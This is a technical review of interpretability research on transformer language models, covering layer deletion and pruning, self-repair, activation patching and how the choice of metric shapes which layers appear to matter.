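Detokenization means joining word fragments and neighbouring words into units, such as a full name. Lad and colleagues found that attention in early layers concentrates on the few tokens just before the current one, and becomes less local with depth. They also found an attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer) in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that seems to join fragments. This head linked the last fragment of words such as "refurbishments" most strongly to the first, and showed no such pattern on unrelated tokens.

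The claim that the early layers are fragile because they do this joining is an interpretation. Lad and colleagues offer another explanation for the first layer's fragility. They regard this layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, so deleting it gives every later layer unfamiliar input. The deletion results can't separate that damage from the loss of a particular computation.

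The evidence for feature engineering comes mostly from probes, simple classifiers that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states. One probe classified whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. Logit-lens readouts at the same depths still had high entropy. Lad and colleagues conclude that these layers build up features of meaning that do not yet shape the prediction. But a successful probe shows that a state contains the information, not that later layers use it. The high entropy might also be partly due to the logit lens being less reliable on intermediate states.

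From about the midpoint of the network, the readouts' entropy and their KL divergence from the final output both fell steadily. "Prediction neurons", feed-forward units whose output weights strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, also became common there. Their share peaked at about 85 per cent of the depth, and the readouts approached the final output fastest in the layers where that share was rising.

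Lad and colleagues interpret this as an ensemble, in which many neurons jointly determine the prediction. To test this, they trained probes on neuron activations to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons outperformed single-neuron probes, and sometimes outperformed the model's own top prediction. The neurons therefore carry complementary information, but the model may not combine it the way the probes did.

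In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber the prediction neurons, and the feed-forward updates are largest. Lad and colleagues propose that these layers sharpen the prediction by removing features that are no longer needed. Besides these correlations, they report an intervention in which they ran each layer in a block of five twice. Repeats in the second half of the model made the final distribution more concentrated than in the intact model, and repeats at 80 to 90 per cent of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

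The deletion and swap curves show only that the output is sensitive to disturbance at the start of the model, less sensitive in the middle and, in some models, sensitive again at the end. The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling lies within the less sensitive middle, so the evidence for it comes from probes, readouts and neuron counts. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate and allow that one layer may take part in several stages.

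### Why a missing layer often does little damage

Residual connections are a large part of the explanation, because they make the final hidden state a sum of the layers' updates. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) reason in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that if these updates were independent, deleting one layer of a 32-layer model would remove one of 32 terms and leave the rest intact.

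The updates depend on each other, because each layer computes its own from the sum so far. Deleting a layer therefore does little harm only if the next layer still receives nearly its usual input, which requires the missing update to be small compared with the stream. Errors also pass through every later layer, so Gromov and colleagues expected early deletions to do more harm than late ones. Veit and colleagues supported the general argument in 2016, when they found that image networks with residual connections kept working after single layers were deleted, while those without them did not.

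Later parts of a model can also offset the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one layer's attention update and found that attention in another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage such compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on general text. They first computed each head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the correct token's score without passing through any later layer. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, let the later layers respond, and recorded how far the score really fell:

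self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, meaning that when one was ablated, later components made up for part of its lost contribution on average. The amount varied so much between tokens that, for a single head, later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on the next, improving the prediction.

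Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the hidden state by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the state, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions are scaled up. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the shorter state raises all scores by 2 per cent. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect across many layers. In one head they studied closely, zeroing the output shortened the state on every token they examined, and substituting output from other text shortened it on 91 per cent.

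Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final feed-forward network made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's lost direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases.

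Some heads also seem to have real backups. In sentences where the model has to repeat a name, some later heads supply the name if researchers disable the heads that normally do so. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same task, and that later ones contribute less when the stream contains evidence that an earlier one has done it. They note that other heads, including those that continue repeated sequences, do not appear to have such backups.

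What a low sensitivity score means depends on which of these mechanisms produced it. If a later neuron cancels most of a head's contribution, the low score is accurate, because the head had little net effect on the intact model's output. If a backup takes over, the score understates the head's role in the intact model. Rescaling is a side effect of the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that the model has a backup. A profile of output divergences can't distinguish between these cases.

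### Removing many layers at once

Pruning removes layers permanently to make a model smaller and faster, and so tests whether a model can do without them. Gromov and colleagues looked for the block of n consecutive layers whose input and output were most alike. They measured likeness by the angle between the two hidden states at the last token:

d = (1/π) · arccos( cosine similarity )

They removed the block with the smallest d from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, then repaired each model by briefly training LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to frozen weight matrices.

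The best blocks to remove were usually deep in the network but did not include the last layer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, accuracy stayed nearly flat as the removed block grew, then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in Llama 2 models, about 35 per cent in Mistral-7B and about 20 per cent in the Qwen models. The repair training changed these scores only modestly.

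Other measures suggested that the deep layers did contribute. Even after repair, the next-token loss rose steadily as Gromov and colleagues pruned more layers. Llama-2-70B also got worse at GSM8K and HellaSwag as soon as they removed any layers. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test like MMLU, so the format alone does not explain the difference. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers hold much of the knowledge while deep ones matter more for reasoning, though they tested this on one model and a handful of benchmarks.

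### Ranking layers by their readouts

Jo, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models*, choose layers to remove without first removing any. They attach a copy of the output head to each layer, run 1,024 multiple-choice science questions through the model, and allow only the answer letters as outputs. For each question and layer they compute a statistic s, by default the entropy of the readout, and its change from the previous layer:

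Δs(ℓ) = s(ℓ) − s(ℓ−1)

From these changes they derive two alternative scores. Directional Desirable Frequency is the share of questions on which the statistic moves the right way, which for entropy means down. Statistical Shift Norm is, in the version they report, the average size of the change in either direction:

DDF(ℓ) = share of questions with Δs(ℓ) < 0

SSN(ℓ) = average over questions of |Δs(ℓ)|

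The method removes the layers with the lowest scores. The two scores can rank layers in opposite orders. A layer that lowers the entropy by a tiny amount on every question gets the highest possible DDF and an SSN close to zero, while a layer that raises the entropy a lot on every question gets a DDF of zero and a high SSN.

Jo and colleagues compared the method with four others on Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. SLEB and ShortenedLLaMA delete layers one at a time and measure the rise in perplexity. SLEB repeats the measurement after each removal. EntroDrop and JointLayerDrop compare hidden states before and after a layer, and JointLayerDrop can remove attention and feed-forward parts separately. The table gives the average accuracy on seven tests as a percentage. The intact model scored 76.5%.

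| Method | 2 layers removed | 4 removed | 8 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aware Block Pruning | 74.6 | 70.5 | 60.9 |
| SLEB | 72.8 | 69.3 | 56.6 |
| ShortenedLLaMA | 73.5 | 65.3 | 56.6 |
| EntroDrop | 67.8 | 51.1 | 47.5 |
| JointLayerDrop | 62.4 | 59.5 | 56.1 |

Task-aware Block Pruning also scored highest on Mistral-7B, about two points above SLEB with eight layers removed. It ranked the layers of Llama-3-8B in 72 seconds, while SLEB took 228.

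The lead over SLEB is less secure than the averages suggest. With eight layers removed from Llama-3-8B, nearly three quarters of it comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, the lead shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.4. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves BoolQ out of its own averages because pruning can tilt a model towards "yes" or "no" and move the score by 20 points or more, regardless of how the model does on other tasks.

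Jo and colleagues also report the best combination of score and statistic for each model, and they compared the combinations on the same seven tests. Some combinations did much worse than the best ones. With untrained output heads and SSN, five of the seven statistics they tried fell below SLEB at eight layers.

One of the seven statistics was the JS divergence between a layer's readout and the final output. With untrained heads and eight layers removed, it was the best statistic for SSN, at 59.0 per cent, but the worst for DDF, at 59.7 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for entropy. The experiment also provides little evidence about early layers, because the method never removes any from the first half of the model. But within the second half, readouts seem to identify removable layers about as well as deletion does.

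### Harmless alone, harmful together

A profile with a long, low middle invites the conclusion that those layers do little and that a model could lose several of them. Su and colleagues tested the second part of this directly. They divided four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters into groups of two layers, and evaluated every possible removal of up to six groups (four in the largest model), about 53,000 pruned models in all. For each removal they computed the cost c, the increase in next-token loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The interaction between groups i and j is then

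c(i and j together) − c(i) − c(j)

If two groups cost 0.1 nats each but 0.35 together, the interaction is 0.15.

In each model, between three and five groups, usually the first ones, were critical, meaning that removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity. Among the rest, removing two nearby groups together generally did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This excess shrank as the groups got farther apart and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. It also mattered more when more groups were removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the actual damage differed from the sum by 7 per cent on average for two groups and by 25 per cent for six.

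Removing the layers that appear least sensitive when tested separately can therefore harm a model's predictions much more than necessary. Su and colleagues removed the four groups of layers that had the smallest effect when removed individually, and these groups tended to lie close together. The resulting perplexity was 33 per cent higher than with the best possible choice of four groups in Qwen3-1.7B, and 581 per cent higher in Gemma-3-4B.

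Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolated what neighbouring layers compute only when they run together. In the example with A and B, running both gives 13.2, A alone gives 12, B alone gives 11 and neither gives 10. The joint part is 13.2 − 12 − 11 + 10 = 0.2, which is B's response to A. The same method extends to three or more layers.

Subtracting this joint part from the hidden state did more damage than subtracting a random vector of the same length in all 35 comparisons, which covered seven models and runs of two to six layers. For three layers of Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809 on average, while the random vector only doubled it. The gap was much smaller in Amber-7B, where the factors were 1.8 and 1.05. A random vector is a lenient comparison, since most random directions probably matter little to later layers. Still, the result is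 hard to reconcile with the view that each layer makes a small, independent correction.

A block may perform a simple computation even if removing it makes the model's predictions much worse. When Su and colleagues replaced each removed run of layers with a single matrix fitted to imitate it, much of the interaction disappeared. The best set of four or more groups had always been spread over two or three places in the network, but with the replacement it was a single block, or a block plus one other short run.

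Even if removing several layers together has little effect, that may be true only on the text used for the test. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, the layers with the least effect on WikiText were middle layers that MMLU accuracy depends on. Pruning methods guided by WikiText removed them, and MMLU accuracy fell to between 24 and 28 per cent, about the level of guessing. When Su and colleagues instead removed a quarter of the layers from deeper in the network, the two models still scored 67 and 68 per cent.

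## At which layers does a change in the prompt alter the output?

Skipping a layer removes its whole update, whatever the prompt is about. To find the layers that matter for a particular difference between prompts, such as a different landmark or a hint about the user's age, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ only in that respect, copy hidden states from one run into the other, and measure how much the output shifts toward that of the run the states came from.

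### Copying a state from one run to another

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs:

1. The source run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its hidden states.
2. The destination run processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records its output.
3. The patched run processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but with one hidden state replaced by its saved counterpart from the source run.

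If the patched run produces "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied state was enough to change the answer. Repeating the patched run for every layer gives a curve showing how this effect varies with depth.

The pair of prompts determines what the curve measures. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that pairing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces information about the landmark, while pairing the English sentence with an Italian one traces information about the language. The curve won't show a layer that does the same thing in both runs, even if that layer is essential.

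Write p(s) and p(d) for the next-token distributions of the source and destination runs, and q(ℓ) for the distribution after patching layer ℓ. A normalised score is then

R(ℓ) = 1 − JS( q(ℓ), p(s) ) / JS( p(d), p(s) )

The score is 0 if the patch leaves the output unchanged and 1 if the output matches the source run. Between these values, a high score overstates how far the probabilities have moved, because JS divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. Suppose the probabilities of "fish", "help" and "memories" are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) in the source run and (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) in the destination run. The JS divergence between the two runs is 0.0462 nats. If the patched run gives (0.60, 0.27, 0.13), its JS divergence from the source run is 0.0055 nats. The score is then 1 − 0.0055/0.0462 = 0.88, although the probability of "fish" has moved only two thirds of the way, from 0.40 to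 0.60. A patch that moved all three probabilities halfway would score 0.74.

The informative part of the curve is the depth at which the score rises, since some of the curve's shape follows from the architecture. If the researcher copies the whole residual stream at the final position, the score must reach 1 by the last layer, because the next-token prediction depends on nothing else after that layer. The score is usually low in the first layers, since little information from the words that differ has reached the final position yet.

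Copying a state from the source run to the destination run tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the source's answer. Copying the other way and checking whether the answer changes tests whether the source run needs its own state. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. If either of two components can supply the answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. The reverse is true if the model needs both. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for patching and removal in an idealised model.

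### Hints about who is asking

Yan and colleagues used patching to find the layers through which hints about a user affect film recommendations. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write conversations of five exchanges each for 50 scenarios. In the cued versions, every user turn contained one hint, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or playground games, but none stated the user's race, gender or age. The neutral versions kept the same topics and replaced the hints with fillers. Every conversation ended with a request for five films.

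The hints suggested that the user was Black, Asian or White, male or female, or a child, adolescent, adult or older adult. Between four and seven of these nine conditions changed the recommendations significantly, depending on the model. The Black and child conditions did so in all five models tested, and the White condition did so in none.

For each layer, the researchers copied the state just after attention from the cued run into the neutral run. They did this only at the last token, because the prompts could differ in length and their earlier positions might not correspond. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models, patched only near the answer for the same reason, and found that a window of eight positions gave more consistent layer curves than patching the full sequence.

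The score of Yan and colleagues differs slightly from the one above. With D as the baseline JS divergence between the cued and neutral outputs, it is

NIE(ℓ) = 1 − JS( q(ℓ), p(cued) ) / (D + 0.005), cut off below 0 and above 1

NIE stands for "normalised indirect effect". The added 0.005 prevents division by a number close to zero, but it also gives a patch with no effect a positive score, about 0.10 when D is 0.046 and 0.5 when D is 0.005. The researchers dropped the 40 per cent of samples with the smallest D in each condition, since a patch has little to restore when the two outputs are nearly the same. The cut-off at 0 hides the damage from a patch that makes the prediction much worse, because its score can't fall below 0.

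Most of the JS divergence in the high-divergence samples came from the openings of film titles, so the score largely measures whether the patched model would start its list with the same film as the cued model. It doesn't directly measure the effect on the other four films.

The researchers ranked the layers by average score for each model and condition and kept the top ten, which is nearly a third of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B. They don't list these layers by number, so we can't tell whether hints take effect at similar depths in different models. Many of the ten are probably late layers. As the paper describes the patch, the last layer would score 1 for any pair of prompts, because only its feed-forward network runs after the patch and that network uses nothing from other positions. When the researchers replaced JS with a symmetric version of KL or with total variation distance, seven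 to nine of the ten layers stayed in the top ten. This suggests the choice of divergence matters little here, though all three measures would favour late layers.

Yan and colleagues measured how far the hints moved the hidden state at the selected layers, relative to the state's length when the model saw only the request for films. In the conditions where hints changed the recommendations most, conversations with larger shifts in the hidden state also tended to have larger changes in recommendations. The correlation between this shift and the difference in the films' plot summaries reached 0.87 for Llama-3-8B with hints that the user was Asian, but was at most 0.34 in any model with hints that the user was White.

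Second, they tried to remove the influence of the hints. They averaged the differences between cued and neutral states into one direction v each for race, gender and age, and reduced that component of the hidden state h as the model wrote:

h′ = h − α (v · h) v

Setting α to 1 removes the component exactly, and larger values reverse its sign. The change was made only at the two to six highest-ranked layers for each characteristic. In Qwen3-8B, applying it to the race direction with α at 5 lowered the share of race-associated films by 12.8 percentage points in conversations that also hinted at age, and by 9.2 points in those that also hinted at gender. Telling the model to ignore race lowered the share by 4.9 and 4.4 points, respectively, and exact removal lowered it by 5.9 and 1.9 points.

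The method was less reliable elsewhere. The targeted share fell significantly in seven of the 18 combinations of model and characteristics, and the other characteristic's share stayed the same in only three of those seven. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points. In one comparison on Mistral-7B, control interventions at sham layers had almost no effect on the recommendations, which is some evidence that the choice of layers mattered.

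### Rewordings that flip an answer

A change in the prompt can also alter the output when it shouldn't. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) took 677 GSM8K problems and either replaced the characters' names or rewrote the numbers in another format, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but not the reworded one. Rewriting numbers caused more flips than changing names in all three models. In Mistral-7B, the flip rates were 63.1 per cent for numbers and 27.3 per cent for names.

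They also used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the top token differed between the two versions. The table gives the averages and the number of flipped answers that patching restored.

| Model | Flip rate | First divergence, flipped | First divergence, not flipped | Restored by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | layer 9.1 | layer 11.6 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | layer 13.0 | layer 14.7 | 43 of 60 |
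| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | layer 17.2 | layer 19.5 | 0 of 60 |

The readouts of flipped pairs diverged about two layers earlier than those of unflipped pairs. This difference is statistically significant but of little use for predicting flips. In a random draw of one flipped and one unflipped pair, the flipped pair diverged earlier only 54 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

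In Mistral and Llama, Han and colleagues predicted flips better from what happened after the first divergence than from the layer where it occurred. Their Cascading Amplification Index is the share of later layers at which the JS divergence between the two readouts rose. In Mistral, the index ranked a flipped pair above an unflipped one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the first divergence layer. In Qwen, it did slightly worse than the first divergence layer. In Mistral, the JS divergence of flipped pairs was about 1.7 times that of stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the final layer. The final-layer ratio is partly a result of the flip itself, since a different answer requires a different final distribution.

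In the patching test, the researchers copied hidden states from the original run into the reworded one at the positions where the two differed. Because recovery rates differed greatly between the models, they concluded that Llama's failures pass through a narrow bottleneck, while those of Mistral and Qwen spread through redundant pathways.

A simpler explanation is that patching worked badly in two of the models. In the earliest layers, copying the states of all the differing words comes close to putting the original words back, so it should restore most answers if the two prompts line up token for token. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" can break that alignment. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) used patching to locate damage from typos. They found that even patching every layer together restored only 67 per cent of failures in Qwen2.5-7B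 and at most 65 per cent in a later Mistral-7B, but 90 per cent in Llama-3-8B. The zero for Qwen is therefore weak evidence about how its failures spread.

Patching can also fail to single out a layer. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching one layer at a time had almost no average effect at any depth in LLaMA-2 13B, but gave full recovery or more at every depth in StableLM-2 1.6B.

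### Where readouts diverge and where interventions work

Han and colleagues also zeroed the attention or feed-forward update of one layer at a time in the reworded run. In Llama, the earliest layer where this restored the right answer averaged 6.4 for attention updates and 8.0 for feed-forward updates, well before the readouts diverged at layer 13.0. The gap was wider in Qwen, where the earliest layer averaged 5.2 for attention and 3.9 for feed-forward updates, and the readouts diverged at 17.2. In Mistral, the readouts diverged first, at 9.1, while the earliest layer averaged 11.8 for attention and 14.9 for feed-forward updates.

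The hidden states differ at earlier layers than the readouts do, so an intervention at an early layer can work. But zeroing may have identified some early layers partly by chance, because a problem counted as restored if zeroing any one of 28 or 32 layers produced the right answer.

Han and colleagues also tried training only layers 3 to 5 of Llama, which fixed 25 of 222 flipped answers. Training selected layers fixed 14 of 195 in Qwen and 15 of 305 in Mistral. This fits their view that Llama's failures are easier to repair, but they did not train other layers for comparison, so the result doesn't show that layers 3 to 5 were the right ones to train.

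Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found a much larger gap in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The model planned research with a partner whose expertise, from school student to professor, showed only in how the partner wrote. A probe identified the partner's level with 79 per cent accuracy at layer 8 (chance was 25 per cent), but its accuracy fell to near chance by layer 40. Patching, whose effect they measured with another probe at the last layer, showed nearly the opposite pattern. Transferring the difference in expertise at layer 8 moved that probe's confidence only 1 per cent of the way towards its value in the source run, compared with 86 per cent at layer 36 and over 90 per cent from layer 40.

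The effect on the output was much smaller than these scores suggest. Patching late layers replaced about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, but the KL and JS divergences were about 10⁻⁸. Both results are possible if one token held almost all the probability, because the other four could then change with hardly any effect on the distribution. So the late layers passed the information on to the last layer, but it barely affected the next token. It might still affect words later in the reply, which this experiment did not measure.

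### How the metric changes the map

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the results of patching depend on the metric. Let r be the source run's answer ("Paris") and r′ the destination run's answer ("Rome"). They compared three ways to measure the effect of a patch:

- Probability: the rise in the probability of r.
- Logit difference: the rise in logit(r) − logit(r′), divided by the gap between the source and destination runs.
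- KL divergence: the fall in KL from the source run's distribution.

One test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Earlier research had found two attention heads that make the model less likely to predict the correct name. Zhang and Nanda patched each head in turn and counted it as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. They detected both heads when they measured the effect by logit difference or KL divergence, but only one when they measured it by probability.

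The head was missed because of a floor effect. In the destination run, "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The detection threshold was a fall of 0.027, and the missed head lowered the probability by 0.022. KL can also miss heads. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, only logit difference detected the two heads.

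The metric also affected which tokens appeared to matter. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the researchers patched feed-forward updates at different positions in the name of a landmark or other subject. The last token of the name had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the name with random noise instead of swapping it, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

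Measuring effects in probability tends to exaggerate peaks because softmax is exponential. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. If several layers each add the same amount to the answer's logit, the one that pushes the answer into the lead will look decisive. Dividing by a small baseline can sharpen a peak further. Zhang and Nanda traced very pronounced peaks in an earlier study of arithmetic to a metric that divides by the answer's probability in the destination run. With that division, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as a ninefold gain, though the answer remains very unlikely.

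Both papers favour logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by changes that raise both answers' logits equally. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch can raise the score just by ruining the prediction. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the source run and −4 in the destination run. A patch that makes all tokens equally likely brings it to 0 and scores (0 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.5. The patch would get no credit under JS, because the output would be no closer to the source run. However, KL and JS also register changes unrelated to the choice between the two answers.

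The choice of metric matters less in some later studies. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) subtracts the KL divergence from the source run from the divergence from the destination run, so that a patch scores well only if it moves the output from one run's towards the other's. The results were close to those from logit difference. In *Weight Patching* (2026), KL and a measure of similarity between internal states picked out nearly the same components. Heimersheim and Nanda still recommend computing several metrics, since each takes little compute once the model has run.

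The results depend on the prompts whichever metric is used. With every metric they tried on GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda saw a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with random noise, but hardly any peak when they replaced it with another subject. They suspect that noise produces internal states that did not occur in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, do not use pairs of contrasting prompts. They look for directions that the gradients of a task's loss share across paraphrases, and rank components by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, this ranking did about as well as fast approximations to patching, or better.

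## Does the answer depend on how the layer is disturbed and what is measured?

The answer depends on both, sometimes enough to change which layers look dispensable. Skipping a layer, overwriting it with a copy of another, and moving it to a different depth each disrupt the computation differently. The measure also matters because a damaged model may still pick the right option on a multiple-choice test when it can no longer generate the answer.

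### Copying a layer or trading places

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compares two tests of whether two layers do the same job. In replacement, the researcher copies one layer's weights into the other's place, so one computation runs twice and the other not at all. In interchange, the two layers trade places and both still run. Let p be the intact model's next-token distribution, p[i←j] the distribution after layer j's weights overwrite layer i's, and p[i↔j] the distribution after the trade. Then

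replacement(i, j) = the larger of mean KL( p ‖ p[i←j] ) and mean KL( p ‖ p[j←i] )

interchange(i, j) = mean KL( p ‖ p[i↔j] )

The means are taken over a set of prompts. Replacement uses the worse result of its two directions, so a pair of layers counts as close only if each can replace the other.

The earlier example with layers A and B shows how much the disturbances differ. The stream starts at 10, A always adds 2, and B adds a tenth of whatever it receives, so the result is 13.2 when neither layer is disturbed.

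| Disturbance | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass A | 11.0 | −2.2 |
| Bypass B | 12.0 | −1.2 |
| Overwrite A with B | 12.1 | −1.1 |
| Overwrite B with A | 14.0 | +0.8 |
| Trade places | 13.0 | −0.2 |

Let a and b be the updates that A and B would each compute from the original stream, and J(A) and J(B) the rates at which those updates change with their input. For small updates, the changes are roughly

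overwriting A with B: (b − a) + J(B)·(b − a)

trading places: J(A)·b − J(B)·a

In the example, a is 2, b is 1, J(A) is 0 and J(B) is 0.1, which gives −1.1 and −0.2. Replacement does little harm only if the two updates are nearly equal, whereas interchange can do little harm even when they are very different, for instance if neither layer responds much to the other's update.

Later layers can shrink or amplify a change made in an earlier layer. Garcia estimated the largest factor by which a layer's update can magnify a small change in its input. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M both have 24 layers, but at layer 20 this factor averaged 0.75 in GPT-2 Medium and 4.5 in Pythia-410M, so the same early error can grow more in Pythia.

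Garcia ran the replacement test on all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, using 100 prompts that included code, dialogue and poetry. Layers 4 and 5 (counting from 0) were the closest pair, at 0.036 nats. The ten closest pairs all came from layers 4 to 11, at no more than 0.043 nats, and 98 pairs were below 0.10. Garcia reports that every pair that includes the first or last layer is above 2 nats, but also that every neighbouring pair except the first two layers is below 0.10. These statements contradict each other for the last two layers, which would have to be both above 2 nats and below 0.10.

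In GPT-2 Medium, interchanging layers gave about the same distances as replacing them. But layers that behave alike need not have similar weights. When Garcia set the weights of both layers 4 and 5 to their average, the KL divergence from the intact model rose to 1.85 nats.

### Two models, two outcomes

Garcia used each test to choose which layers to remove from larger models, then measured how much perplexity rose on 5,000 words of Wikipedia. The table also includes the result for one random choice of layers, where the paper reports it.

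| Model | Removed | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | layer 17: +2.5% | layer 32: +11.2% | layer 10: +6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 15, 17, 20: +10.2% | 28, 31, 32: +48.1% | 10, 20, 25: +17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 15, 17–20: +45.4% | 25, 28, 30–32: +116.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | layer 25: +9.2% | layer 11: +9.2% | layer 3: +20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 24–26: +40.3% | 9–11: +39.1% | 14, 19, 22: +40.4% |
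| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 22–26: +85.0% | 7–11: +84.7% | 3, 6, 16, 19, 29: +142.1% |

In Qwen, the gap is too large to be due to chance in which passages were tested. With three layers removed, the 95 per cent interval for perplexity was 12.0 to 14.9 when the layers were chosen by interchange and 16.2 to 19.8 when they were chosen by replacement.

In Llama, the two tests perform about equally well but choose completely different layers. With three layers removed, both did only slightly better than the random choice, by 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points. The deletion-based method SLEB removed layers 10, 11 and 25 and raised perplexity by only 28.3 per cent. These layers come from both of the regions that the two tests had separately chosen.

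It is less clear that the two tests produced the choices in Qwen. By the paper's rule, each layer's score is its smallest distance to any other layer, and the lowest-scoring layers are chosen first. In the published distances, the closest pair is layers 25 and 26 by interchange (0.056 nats) and layers 15 and 17 by replacement (0.171 nats). Interchange should therefore have started with 25 or 26 instead of 17, and replacement with 15 or 17 instead of 32. The choices may come from earlier measurements, since Garcia later remeasured the distances with more and longer prompts.

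Garcia also considered only layers 15 to 21 when using interchange to choose sets of three and five layers. Without that restriction, the degradation was 15.3 per cent for three layers and 55.1 per cent for five. In a separate, smaller run on Qwen, the degradation from removing single layers correlated more closely with replacement distance than with interchange distance (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62). The removal results still show that Qwen's predictions depend much more on layers 28, 31 and 32 than on layers 15, 17 and 20, but they are weaker evidence that interchange is the better way to identify the layers that matter most.

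### Equal length, unequal damage

A researcher can also disturb a layer by adding a vector to its hidden state, which makes the size of the disturbance easy to control. But two vectors of the same length can have very different effects. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction that later layers use, with a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A random vector of length 10 would move the state only about 0.16 along that direction, while a vector of the same length pointing that way would move it by 10.

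In experiments on GPT-2, too, random directions were relatively harmless. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), substituting purely random vectors caused a much smaller average KL divergence than substituting mixtures of real hidden states. Random vectors with the same overall spread as real states did about as much damage as the real mixtures, which suggests that they are a fairer control. In *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), however, a tiny step along the difference between two real states changed the loss faster than a step in either kind of random direction from layer 3 onward. Both results can hold because the first study measured the effect of a full substitution and the second measured the effect of an infinitesimal step.

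The length of a disturbance is a poor guide to its effect on the prediction, even at the last hidden state, where only the output head remains. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) moved this state along the directions that the output matrix shrinks most. These moves changed the scores less than random moves of the same length, but on average they changed the prediction several times as much. This happens because those directions carry much of the difference between the leading candidates, and a small change in the gap between the top two scores can reverse their order.

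One remedy is to match disturbances by their effect on the output. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal states of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. A model that said yes might only have been reacting to its own degraded output, so Ferrara wanted a random disturbance that degraded the output equally. The method adjusts the length η of the random vector until

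mean JS( intact, random vector of length η ) ≈ mean JS( intact, targeted change )

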